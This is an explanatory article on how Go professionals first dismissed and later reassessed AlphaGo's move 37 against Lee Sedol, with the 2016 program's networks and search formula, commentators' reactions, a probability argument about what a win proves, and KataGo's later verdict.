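# How professional Go players came to reassess AlphaGo's unconventional moves

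## Go, its professionals and how AlphaGo chose a move

Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the strongest players in the game's history, by four games to one. Expert commentators on the match thought several of its moves were mistakes. Professionals now admire some of those moves and play them in their own games, but still consider others errors. These judgments are hard to understand without knowing the basic ideas of Go and something about how the program worked.

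### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, and a stone or connected group comes off the board only when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the program's first public announcement, describes the aim as capturing stones or surrounding empty space.

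Black goes first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points, called komi. The Lee match used Chinese rules and a komi of 7.5 (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*), and the half point rules out a tie. A special rule covers the ko, a shape in which the two sides could otherwise keep recapturing a single stone forever. The player who has just lost the stone must play elsewhere before recapturing, and so looks for a threat that the opponent has to answer. Players have a limited number of these threats and can waste them through carelessness.

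Territory is the empty points that a player has surrounded. It takes the fewest stones to surround in the corners, where two edges of the board form part of the boundary, and the most in the centre, so players traditionally open in the corners and then spread along the sides. Influence is the effect of stones on the open area around them, before that area is worth any definite number of points. Baker and Fan (2017) point out in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that nobody can measure influence exactly. Lucas Baker worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Fan Hui is the European champion whom the program beat in 2015.

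Players count lines from the edge. Stones on the third line take territory along the side, and stones on the fourth line build influence towards the centre. An old saying warns that there is only defeat on the second line, because a row of stones there gains a few points and gives the opponent a wall above it. Baker and Fan describe a game in which AlphaGo nevertheless played six stones along the second line for four points of territory. In their view, the stones were worth it because they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from the top and bottom until it was winning.

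A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to limit its growth towards the centre. It is typically played on the fourth line against a stone on the third, which gives one side a little more territory and the other a little more influence. A slack move gains less than the position allows.

Players usually play in the corners first, so they have studied them most. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner that both sides accept as fair, often because one gets territory and the other influence. Players disagree about how much influence is worth, and so about which sequences are fair. In the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of joseki, the usual line gives one player the corner and the other the side. AlphaGo often preferred to let itself be shut in, taking territory and leaving Black a powerful wall. Most players would not have considered this,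 Baker and Fan write, but White's later play showed that the wall was worth less than it looked, and Black could even find it under attack. Judgments of the 3-3 invasion also depended on the value of influence. In this move, a player places a stone on the third line from both edges, inside a corner that the opponent has claimed with a 4-4 stone (one on the fourth line from both edges). According to the textbooks, it gave away too much influence to be played in the opening.

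### How professionals judged a move

Professional Go players hold ranks from 1-dan to 9-dan, the highest. Most begin very young; Lee turned professional at 12. Before strong programs existed, players had no way to look up whether a move was good. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, and neither a person nor a machine can read an opening through to the end of the game.

Professionals relied first on their teachers, who passed on the joseki and the proverbs and corrected pupils' games. Some of the proverbs contradict each other, and part of becoming strong is learning when to ignore one. Professionals also relied on shared analysis. After a game, the players and their colleagues would replay it on the board and argue over the alternatives. *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (Hassabis and Fan, 2017) describes one such session at a Go school in Beijing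 in 2016. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and the champions Nie Weiping and Gu Li joined Fan in rebuilding from memory the opening of one of AlphaGo's games with Lee, to show Google's chief executive what was beautiful about it. When players could not settle a point by reading out the variations, they usually accepted the opinion of the strongest player present.

Tournament results were the slower check on a new move, which spread if strong players kept winning with it and fell out of use if they kept losing. Opinion could change greatly this way. In 1933 two players in Japan, Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen, began to question the corner-first opening and to play for central influence from the start. Experiments of those years included a first move on the centre point of the board. Radical innovation continued for three or four years, and later opening theory kept only some of it.

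These methods were much less reliable for judging a program. Professionals studied AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance in each game against Lee, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. The Fan Hui games were from October 2015, though, and AlphaGo had improved a good deal by March. Professionals also had trouble judging games in progress. According to the British Go Association's report of the press conference, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, remarked that the professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead during the second game in Seoul.

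### How the 2016 AlphaGo picked a move

DeepMind published the details of the version that beat Fan Hui, and the figures below are for that version. The version that played Lee had the same design, but with better networks, a better search and faster hardware.

AlphaGo's starting point was a policy network, which takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose millions of adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. DeepMind first trained it only to imitate human players, using some 30 million moves from games between strong players, most of them amateurs, on an internet server. It learned to predict the human's move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 percent.

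A copy of the network then trained by self-play, playing games against earlier copies of itself. After each batch, the training made the moves from won games more probable and the moves from lost games less so. This took one day and 10,000 batches of 128 games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The self-play network won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program, when it played its first choice without looking ahead. The imitator won 11 percent.

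DeepMind then used the self-play network to build the value network, which takes a position and estimates who will win. It was trained on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game and paired with that game's result. Positions from the same game look alike and share a result, so using many of them would have encouraged the network to memorise games. Ideally the network would give the outcome under perfect play, but nobody knows what perfect play is. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) explains that the network instead learned to approximate the outcome when the self-play policy network plays both sides from that position onwards. A "win rate" is an estimate of this kind, not a count of games played.

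Finally there was the search, which combined these parts during an actual game. AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations by running a great many simulations from the current position. At each branching point *s* a simulation followed the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, *P* is the probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. The second term is a bonus for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. If the policy network gives one move a probability of 30 percent and another 0.01 percent, the first starts with a bonus 3,000 times as large, so the search tries it first. Each visit shrinks that bonus, and after about 3,000 visits the two bonuses are equal. If simulations through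 the unlikely move then give better results, its *Q* rises and the search tries it more often.

When a simulation reached a new position *s<sub>L</sub>*, the program evaluated it in two ways and mixed the answers, in the form that *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) sets out:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\,v_\theta(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

The first part is the value network's estimate. The second, *z<sub>L</sub>*, is the result of a rollout, in which a much cruder network quickly played out the rest of the game. This network matched expert moves only 24 percent of the time but took just two millionths of a second to choose a move. The weight λ set the balance between the two parts. AlphaGo then used the combined value to update the averages for all the moves leading to that position. When its time was up, it played the move that had done best in simulation.

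The probabilities *P* came from the imitator because AlphaGo played better with it than with the self-play network. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), this was probably because humans choose among a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best one. For the value network, the version that came out of self-play was better. AlphaGo therefore looked first at moves humans were likely to play, but judged the resulting positions from its own experience. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto that the program could "overwhelm that bias" when it discovered better outcomes, and named move 37 of the second game as a great example of its unconventional choices.

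The training results and the rollouts recorded who won but not by how much, so AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin. In an example from Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo chooses a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. With a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, whatever the margin, the first option averages 0.98 and the second 0.60.

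Its first game against Ke Jie in 2017 went this way. AlphaGo took an early lead of 10 to 15 points, according to the Engadget report in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*, and won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Human players also simplify when they are ahead, but they count points as they go, and a move that gives up three points for no visible reason looks slack to them. When AlphaGo plays such a move, it might be slack, or it might turn a comfortable lead into a nearly certain win.

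### The matches

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, 2-dan, European champion | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol, 9-dan | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 to early January 2017 | Leading professionals, online, as "Master" | AlphaGo won 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie, 9-dan, world number one | AlphaGo won 3–0 |
| Published 18 October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero against the version that beat Lee | AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 |

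These results are not equally strong evidence. The Fan Hui match took place behind closed doors. Lee had two hours a game plus overtime, while the "Master" games were all fast, which put a human at a greater disadvantage than a machine. The count of 60 comes from the European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*; CGTN's *Who's next?* counts 61 because it includes a draw after a network connection dropped. The players who lost to "Master" did not know for certain that they were facing AlphaGo until DeepMind confirmed it on 4 January.

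The program also changed between matches. According to Okun's report from the Ke Jie match, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told an audience in China that the versions that beat Fan and Lee had learned from human games, while "Master" had learned from the self-play games of earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match, and in *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) hoped that other developers would use its published methods to build strong programs. Developers did so, building open-source programs such as Leela Zero and later KataGo, which is free, stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, and now the usual tool for analysing games.

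### Three kinds of evidence about a move

The result of the game was available at once, but it is the weakest guide to any single move. A game between strong players runs to about 200 moves, and the winner will have made some poor ones. Maddison said after the match that it is generally hard in Go to decide which moves were decisive. A win shows that a strange move did not lose the game. It also makes the move more likely to have been good, since the player who made it has turned out to be strong. Professionals had always treated a champion's odd choices this way.

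A program's estimates can be used to judge a move by comparing the win rate after it with the win rates after the alternatives. During the Lee match only DeepMind had these numbers. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances had been high from the middle of the second game, when the commentators could not say who was leading. Michael Redmond, the 9-dan who provided the English commentary, said at the end of the match that the program could be a huge study tool for professionals once they had it at home. AlphaGo's own estimate is hardly independent evidence about its move, however, because the same networks produced both. If the value network misread a position, the move and the win rate would be wrong together. A later and stronger program provides better evidence, especially if it learned without the same human games, but its win rate, like AlphaGo's, describes how the game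 would go between players like itself.

Adoption by other professionals takes months or years to show, and it is the only one of the three in which a player risks something by using the move. An early example came from Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's top players, who tried AlphaGo's "Magic Sword" line in a tournament and won. Ke Jie began his first game against AlphaGo in 2017 by playing on a 3-3 point, an opening move that AlphaGo favoured and humans rarely played, and lost. These games show that two of the best players in the world thought AlphaGo's ideas good enough to use in serious games, at a time when no professional could run the program at home. Neither result is much evidence of whether the opening itself was good.

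Professionals' adoption of a move is also imperfect evidence of its quality, because they follow fashion and copy winners. Once they had KataGo on their own computers, adoption was no longer independent of the programs' estimates, since a player may choose a move only because the program rates it highly.

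## Move 37 as commentators judged it on the day

Commentators judged move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, played on 10 March 2016, from the stones on the board and their opinion of the program. They had none of the kinds of evidence described above. Nobody knew who would win, only DeepMind could see the program's win rates, and other professionals had not yet had a chance to try the move.

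### The position

Lee, playing White, placed move 36 at Q11 to claim territory on the right side of the board. (Players name a point by a letter for its column, from the left and skipping I, and a number for its row, from the bottom.) Column Q is the fourth from the right edge, so the stone was on the fourth line. AlphaGo replied with a shoulder hit on the fifth line at P10, diagonally below Lee's stone and one line closer to the centre.

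Players had good reason to make shoulder hits on the fourth line rather than the fifth. A shoulder hit lets the opponent push along underneath it, and each push secures the empty points between the new stone and the edge. A push along the third line secures two points, and players had long considered the attacker's influence a fair exchange. A push along the fourth line secures three, while the attacker's wall is only one line closer to the centre. The outer four lines contain 240 of the board's 361 points, so a player who concedes them must gain a great deal in the middle.

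P10 could easily look naive. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written before the third game, describes a first impression of it as a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side by playing Q10. Redmond, on the English commentary, said P7 would have been more normal. It would have supported the black stones in the lower right and left Black the option of sliding into White's side at R8.

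Black's stones in that area already looked strange. Kierulf (2016), who writes Go software, went through the odd moves in *AlphaGo Don't Care* on the day of the game. At move 13, where professionals extend along the bottom, AlphaGo played at the top of the board. Move 15 was a peep, which threatens to cut through a gap between enemy stones. Professionals usually extend along the bottom first and save the peep until much later. Kierulf, who already knew the result, wrote that moves 29 and 37 made the peep work and that Black ended up with ten points of territory there.

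Lee answered P10 at P11 instead of pushing at Q10, because he felt he had to defend the area to the north. Late in the game Black forced White's boundary on the right back by two lines, to the second line between S10 and S7, so White never got all the territory that P10 had seemed to give away.

The idea of giving up fourth-line territory for the centre also had a precedent. On the day of the game, Robert Jasiek, a regular on a Go forum, pointed out that when Takemiya, a 9-dan, was building a huge centre, he had played on the sixth line to reduce an opponent's area and let the opponent take territory on the fourth. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move.

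### What professionals expected of AlphaGo

Most professionals expected Lee to win easily and gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, and said the critical point was not to lose a single game. He reasoned that Fan was not at his level and that the program had had only a few months to improve. Lee's remarks come from the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, for which Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact* provides a machine transcript. Another speaker in the film guesses that "99.999%" of the Go community expected an easy win for Lee.

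The Fan Hui games had also given professionals an idea of AlphaGo's style. According to Wikipedia, experts found errors in them, particularly a lack of awareness of the whole board. Redmond thought the openings were too orthodox, and too simple for Black, who has to play fast or aggressively to make up for the komi. Professionals therefore expected a competent imitator of human play that was weaker at judging the whole board. A fifth-line shoulder hit depends on that judgment, because it trades definite points on one side for something vague in the centre. Professionals would probably have looked for the idea behind the move if a famous human champion had played it, but from AlphaGo it could just as well have been another lapse.

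DeepMind's own team was not sure of the program either. Coconote's transcript includes a conversation from shortly before the match about a test in which AlphaGo had won one game and lost another. The loss would have made the team "look extremely foolish" in public. Fan, whom DeepMind had hired as an adviser after beating him, had found a serious weakness. In some positions the program misjudged the situation completely, treating dead groups of stones as alive or live groups as dead. The team did not expect to fix this before the match, so a baffling move from AlphaGo could have been a malfunction.

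The first game, on 9 March, weakened the case for favouring Lee. Redmond saw nothing original in it but thought AlphaGo was "just plainly strong". In the film's footage of that game, commentators call one of AlphaGo's moves a clear mistake, then count the score and find the program ahead. One of them says the move seems like a mistake but is not.

Near the start of game 2, a member of the AlphaGo team told viewers of the English stream that the program does not care about its margin of victory, and agreed that a slow-looking move could be a sign that it rated its chances highly. This did not help much in interpreting move 37, because the game was still in the opening and no one thought AlphaGo had a lead to protect.

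### Reactions during the game

Lee was out of the room, smoking, when AlphaGo chose the move. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who played the program's moves on the board, placed the stone.

Redmond was commentating on DeepMind's stream with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, whose author was watching live, reports that Redmond thought the move was a transmission error somewhere between the program and the commentators' board. This was a sensible suspicion, because a person copied each move from a screen to the real board, and the commentators then copied it to theirs. On the forum, a viewer joked about Huang realising mid-game that he had misplaced a stone.

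The best-known reaction is "I thought it was a mistake", which writers often credit to Redmond. In Coconote's transcript it directly follows "That's a very surprising move", and the two remarks read like an exchange between two people, though the transcript does not name the speakers. Garlock may well have made the second remark, so the usual credit to Redmond is unproven. "Mistake" could also mean either a bad move or a stone on the wrong point, which is what Redmond suspected. Someone who meant the latter was not giving an opinion on AlphaGo's strategy.

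Other live comments in the film are more curious than critical. Speakers note that the move is a little high and that nobody normally plays a shoulder hit on the fifth line. One calls it exciting and original, the kind of move people play Go for. Another did not expect it and does not yet know whether it is good or bad. It is hard to tell who made each remark, because the film mixes commentary from several rooms and there was a second English commentary, by Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan, with Andrew Jackson. These speakers did not yet know the result of the game, and none of them called the move wrong.

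According to a harsher story, Gu Li, one of China's leading players, laughed at the move as weak. The story comes from *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that emeraldemon opened on the day of the game. A user called Shenoute wrote there of having seen comments about a move that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals had laughed at and called "4-5p level", and asked whether it was the shoulder hit. Another user replied that Gu Li and the others might have to reconsider. The story is hearsay from someone who was not sure which move it concerned, and no first-hand account from Gu Li or anyone in the room with him supports it. "4-5p" means the level of a 4-dan or 5-dan professional, which is dismissive of a move in a match against Lee but still describes a professional's move.

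Fan Hui, who was in Seoul as a referee, gave the fullest account of changing his mind. In the film, he says the move first shocked him. He thought a human would never play it because it was "just bad", though he could not say why. The more he looked at it, the more he felt something change. Perhaps humans thought it was bad, but for AlphaGo, "why not?" He then saw that the stone made all the black stones played before it work together, like a network with links everywhere. The University of Toronto also reports that he called the move strange but beautiful.

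Fan's reason is about the position and does not depend on who won. It also fits Kierulf's explanation that the shoulder hit rescued the earlier peep. But Fan told the story on camera afterwards, when he knew AlphaGo had won, and he was working with DeepMind. He had also lost five games to the program and spent months studying it, so he had more practice than anyone else at taking its odd moves seriously.

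Fan says that Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying to move 37, when a player would normally take a minute or two over such a move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* gives the time as over 15 of his remaining 95 minutes. The figures may differ because only one includes the time he spent away from the board while his clock was running. Lee had used about 25 of his 120 minutes on his first 18 moves, less than a minute and a half each, so this reply took roughly ten times as long.

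This hurt Lee later in the game. By the last quarter he had run out of main time and had to make each move within a minute, and the same post suggests that he stumbled for lack of time. A surprising move can therefore help to win a game even if it is no better than the ordinary alternative, because it takes up the opponent's time and unsettles them. The post compares the move's effect on Lee with Garry Kasparov's play against the chess computer Deep Blue, which the post's author had measured at 200 rating points below Kasparov's usual form.

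### The press conference and the next day

Lee resigned after move 211, more than ten points behind. At the press conference he said he was speechless. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that he said he had never felt ahead. According to Motherboard, he also called AlphaGo's game near-perfect and said he never thought its moves were unreasonable. Taken literally, that includes move 37, though it is also the sort of generous thing a losing champion says. Hours earlier, he had needed a quarter of an hour to decide how to answer that move.

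Redmond had warmed to the game as a whole by then. In the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016), he describes AlphaGo's moves as "innovative and dangerous looking" and says the program managed to make them work. In comments Hassabis published on Google's blog, Redmond found great beauty in the opening and said AlphaGo, already strong in the middle game and endgame, was now strong in the opening too.

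People disagreed about what had decided the game. The British Go Association's report gives move 37 as "apparently" the turning point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that the move won the game and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Yoo Changhyuk, a 9-dan who commentated in Korean, did not mention move 37 in the remarks that Hassabis published. He thought Lee had played safe, entered the endgame and then lost through mistakes in overtime, which would mean that move 37 had little to do with the result. According to Shenoute, Kim Myungwan was saying around move 150 that Lee had made no mistakes, except perhaps not starting a ko at the top. If Lee had made none, AlphaGo must have gained its advantage with good moves, and move 37 would be an obvious candidate.

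AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances could not settle for outsiders whether the commentators were right. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* asks whom anyone could consult, other than AlphaGo, to check them.

On Friday 11 March, a rest day, Redmond went over the first two games with Garlock for the American Go E-Journal. He said move 37 had really surprised him, and he was pretty sure it had surprised Lee too. He had been hoping to see a change from the Fan Hui games, and he was pleased that AlphaGo had played fast, unconventional moves and put pressure on Lee from the start. He called it "an exquisite game". But he had thought that Lee had a good chance of winning until the middle game, and that AlphaGo had then subtly built up its lead after Lee played a few slack moves. Lee had taken territory early and let AlphaGo move freely around the board, which was not Lee's usual style.

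Redmond's praise here is for the opening and the game. He called the shoulder hit itself surprising, unlikely and interesting, but did not claim to have worked out whether it was better than P7. His opinion had plainly changed since he wondered about a transmission error, and the biggest change was in his opinion of AlphaGo as a player.

Lee's most famous comment on the move came later. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine based on probability calculation, and that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." The film places a version of this remark just after Lee's return to the board, which makes it look like his reaction at the time, but it comes from an interview, and he said nothing of the sort at the press conference. DeepMind has adopted the description. Ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) wrote of "a single creative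 play" in *From games to biology and beyond*. Lee could say better than anyone how the move felt to face, but calling it creative does not settle whether a stronger player would have chosen it, since a move can be original without being good.

### The one-in-ten-thousand figure

Redmond also said in his recap that one of the programmers had dug into the files and found that the possibility of playing the move was something like one in ten thousand. David Silver, who led the research, explained in the film that he checked what AlphaGo had computed after hearing the professionals say almost unanimously that no human would have chosen move 37. The program had put the probability that a human player would choose it at 1 in 10,000. The journal article *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes the figure the same way.

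The one in ten thousand figure came from the policy network, so it predicts how likely players like those in the training games, who were mostly amateurs, were to choose the move. Redmond's wording could suggest that AlphaGo itself had only that chance of playing it, but the program played the move its search preferred, even if the policy network rated that move unlikely. The network produced the figure by generalising from other games, not from a count of human moves in 10,000 similar positions, because there were no similar positions to count.

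After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board were empty, so a player choosing one at random would pick P10 about once in 325 tries. The policy network estimated that a human was some 30 times less likely than that to play there. It had learned the convention well enough to rank P10 with the pointless moves that nobody plays, as most of the commentators would have done.

AlphaGo's policy network estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37. That estimate could not show whether the move was bad or only unfashionable, because both kinds are rare in human games. The estimate for Lee's move 78 in game 4, which beat AlphaGo, was also one in ten thousand.

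Redmond admitted that he did not understand how the program had got from such a low score to playing the move. His picture of it was roughly right, though. He said that the move happened to be on the edge of AlphaGo's search and that the analysis of the variations had promoted it. The formula for the search shows how this could happen. Because each visit shrinks a move's bonus, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has to wait until the bonuses of the other moves have fallen to its own level. If all the moves are giving similar results, this happens when

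$$\frac{P}{1+N} = 0.0001, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N = 10{,}000\,P - 1$$

for each of the others, where *P* is the move's probability and *N* the number of times the search has tried it. The probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so together the others need a little under 10,000 tries. The search therefore first looks at a one in ten thousand move after about 10,000 simulations. Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, and in the first game it took more than a minute over each move. At that speed it would have reached P10 after a second or so. This is a rough calculation, since the true number depends on how well the other moves were doing, but it shows that the low probability delayed the move without ruling it out.

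After that, the results counted for more than the probability. If the continuations from P10 turned out better than those from P7 and other normal moves, P10 got more simulations despite its small bonus. A member of DeepMind's team said during game 1 that the search typically looked more than 50 moves ahead. From move 37, that would reach about move 90, far enough to include much of the fighting over the centre. Human players cannot read that far ahead in the opening, when there are many possible continuations, so they rely on what usually works, in this case the rule against fifth-line shoulder hits.

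Silver said the program "went beyond its human guide". That fairly describes what happened between the two networks, but it does not show that the value network was right about the resulting positions. The team knew from the misjudged groups in its tests that the program's evaluations could be badly wrong. The 2016 figure measures how unusual the move was. Finding out whether it was good requires a stronger judge. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same move after one preliminary exchange.

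### How much a win proves

On the evening of 10 March, commentators had no stronger player or program to judge Move 37. They knew that AlphaGo had won, but a win is much weaker evidence than it seems that a particular move was good.

Suppose a good move at this point would have left AlphaGo with a 50 percent chance of winning and a poor move with 45 percent. A drop of five percentage points for one move in the opening is a serious error between strong players. Suppose also that before the result someone thought "good" and "poor" equally likely. The probability that the move was good, given the win, is then

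$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.50}{0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.45} = \frac{0.50}{0.95} \approx 0.53$$

AlphaGo's win raised the estimated probability that the move was good from 50 percent to 53 percent, while a loss would have lowered it to about 48 percent. The result is weak evidence because AlphaGo would often have won even if the move had been poor.

Playing more games from the same position would help, but slowly. With these numbers, a good move wins half the time and a poor one nearly half, so it would take almost 600 games, on average, to become 95 percent sure that a good move was good. No human player can test a move this way, and strong players adopted or dropped new moves after far fewer tournament games.

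A better argument starts from the player. Each win makes it more likely that AlphaGo is very strong, and a very strong player's odd moves are more likely to be good than a weak player's. A professional in early 2016 might have reasoned along these lines. There is a 10 percent chance that AlphaGo is stronger than Lee and wins three games in four, and a 90 percent chance that it is weaker and wins 7.5 percent of its games, the middle of the professionals' estimate. When a player stronger than Lee makes a strange move, it is good 80 percent of the time, and when a weaker one does, 20 percent. These numbers are invented for the sake of illustration, apart from the 7.5 percent. They give the following picture:

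| AlphaGo's wins so far | Chance that it is stronger than Lee | Chance that a strange move is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 53% | 52% |
| 2 | 92% | 75% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% |

The wins in this table are much stronger evidence than the win in the earlier calculation because the two theories about AlphaGo give a win very different probabilities. A win is ten times as likely if the program is stronger than Lee, but only 1.1 times as likely if a single move was good. One of AlphaGo's developers said on the English stream that DeepMind used the same version throughout the match, so the program that played move 37 was the one that had won game 1.

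The commentators seem to have come to view the shoulder hit differently because their opinion of AlphaGo had risen. On Thursday afternoon, they could take a strange move by the program for a transmission error. By Saturday, when it had won the third game as well, Redmond was saying that AlphaGo would inspire a new type of opening, and a commentator in the film was calling it the strongest player in the history of Go. Nobody had published a refutation or a proof of the move in the meantime.

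However many games AlphaGo wins, the last column of the table never rises above 80 percent, because that is the share of a strong player's strange moves that turn out well. Being surer than that about move 37 requires examining the move itself. The 80 percent is also the least certain of the numbers. Professionals had a rough sense, from many years of games, of how often a human champion's odd moves were good, but they had no such experience with a program, whose errors did not have to resemble a human champion's. AlphaGo could be stronger than any human in most positions and still be badly wrong in a few, as Fan had found out before the match. In game 4 it lost after a strange move that was a mistake.

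Even after AlphaGo lost game 4, Song Taegon, a 9-dan who commentated in Korean, said in remarks Hassabis published that people had begun to rethink moves they once considered undesirable or bad.

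## Move 37 as later Go programs judge it

Six months after the match, DeepMind published commentaries on all five of Lee's games and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself shortly beforehand. Fan Hui wrote them with the help of Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, both Chinese 9-dans, as Garlock reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016). The commentaries included some of AlphaGo's estimates during play, which only DeepMind had seen in March.

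Gu Li laughed at move 37 on the day it was played, if the forum story about him is true. By September he had studied the games at length, and Fan was telling readers of AlphaGo that "we found its ideas both exciting and inspiring". Fan was praising AlphaGo's play as a whole, so the quotation does not show how far Gu Li's opinion of move 37 had changed.

Fan (2016) used the same method throughout *Challenge Match*, the commentary on game 5. He gave AlphaGo's win rate at intervals, showed the continuation it preferred where this differed from the game, and added what professionals had found since. Some of the professional analysis did not depend on the program. Nie Weiping checked one opening sequence with a technique professionals call tewari. He removed four white stones and four black ones that roughly cancelled out, then looked at what remained. Black's remaining stones were inefficient,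 so Nie agreed with AlphaGo that White had done better.

Fan praised White's move 40 in game 5, a jump towards the centre, because it loosely connected groups on the left and right and began to form a web around the middle of the board. He had explained move 37 similarly, saying it made Black's earlier stones work together. Fan may well have noticed something real about how AlphaGo plays, but a commentator who knows that the program won can connect almost any central stone to the groups around it. His explanation also does not compare move 37 with the ordinary alternatives, a comparison that required a stronger player than AlphaGo.

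### KataGo's evaluation

KataGo is far stronger than the AlphaGo that Lee faced. In the summer of 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest human player, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap, which Lantz, in *go lives*, describes as roughly equal to one extra move at the start. Lee played AlphaGo without a handicap and won one game in five.

AI Sensei, a website that analyses games with KataGo, published its analysis of game 2 in December 2019. KataGo would have made one exchange first and played the shoulder hit at P10 on move 39 instead of move 37. An exchange is a move that the opponent needs to answer, together with the answer, and players often make one to fix the shape of an area before playing nearby. AI Sensei gives neither the version of KataGo nor the number of simulations. Both could affect the order, since a newer network or a longer search can easily reverse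 two moves rated almost equally.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has given a fuller account. He describes himself as a middling amateur dan player and relies on his long experience with KataGo's analyses rather than his own strength. He says that a recent KataGo network gives P10 a probability of about 25 percent before any search, and that the evaluation of the position changes little over that move and the two or three around it. In his view, Lee's reply was fine, both players had other moves that were about as good, and P10 was a good move but not a uniquely good one.

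Another participant in the same online discussion reported that KataGo rates the shoulder hit as very good but not the best move, and Lee's reply at P11, which he chose after a long think, as the best available. If that is right, it explains why the textbook objection to P10, that White gains territory by pushing underneath, mattered little here: the push was a weaker reply than P11.

### One in ten thousand and one in four

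AlphaGo's policy network gave P10 a probability of one in ten thousand, and Wu's figure is 2,500 times as high. The two figures are compatible because they are predictions of different players' moves.

AlphaGo's figure estimated how likely a human player was to choose P10. KataGo's policy network learns instead from games that KataGo plays against itself. At each position in those games, the search divides its simulations among the possible moves, and training pushes the network's probability for each move *a* towards that move's share:

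$$P(a) \approx \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

Here *N(a)* is the number of simulations that went through move *a*. A figure of 25 percent means the network predicts that about a quarter of KataGo's simulations will go through P10, not that P10 has a 25 percent chance of being the best move. The remaining 75 percent is spread over other moves, which fits Wu's remark that there were other good ways to play.

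So in 2016 it could be true both that hardly any human would play the move and that a well-trained program would consider it at once. A program trained on more recent human games might estimate a higher probability of a human playing it. Wu suggests that professionals who have practised with strong programs may now have different intuitions about such positions.

The probability also affects how soon a search examines the move. By the formula in the previous section, AlphaGo had to run about 10,000 simulations before it first tried P10. With a probability of 0.25, each other move only has to drop to a bonus of 0.25, which takes

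$$N = 4P - 1$$

tries for a move of probability *P*. The other moves share a probability of 0.75, so together they need at most two tries, and the search reaches P10 by its third simulation if the early results are similar. AlphaGo's search had to overrule its policy network to play the move, while a modern network proposes it straight away.

Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the move must have had a very high action value, meaning the average result *Q* in the search formula, to overcome such a low probability. A very high value seems to sit badly with Wu's view that other moves were about as good. But the hurdle was lower than it sounds. In the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind described in print, the full bonus was

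$$u(s,a) = 5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Suppose the search has run 100,000 simulations, which takes AlphaGo about ten seconds, and 40,000 of them have gone to a normal move with a probability of 30 percent. That move's bonus is 5 × 0.3 × 316 / 40,001, or about 0.012. The bonus for P10 is almost zero, so P10 gets the next simulation only if its *Q* is higher by 0.012, which on the scale from −1 to +1 is a lead of 0.6 percentage points in win rate. A slight preference for the shoulder hit would therefore have been enough for AlphaGo, and a stronger program could easily rate the two moves equal.

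### How far to trust KataGo here

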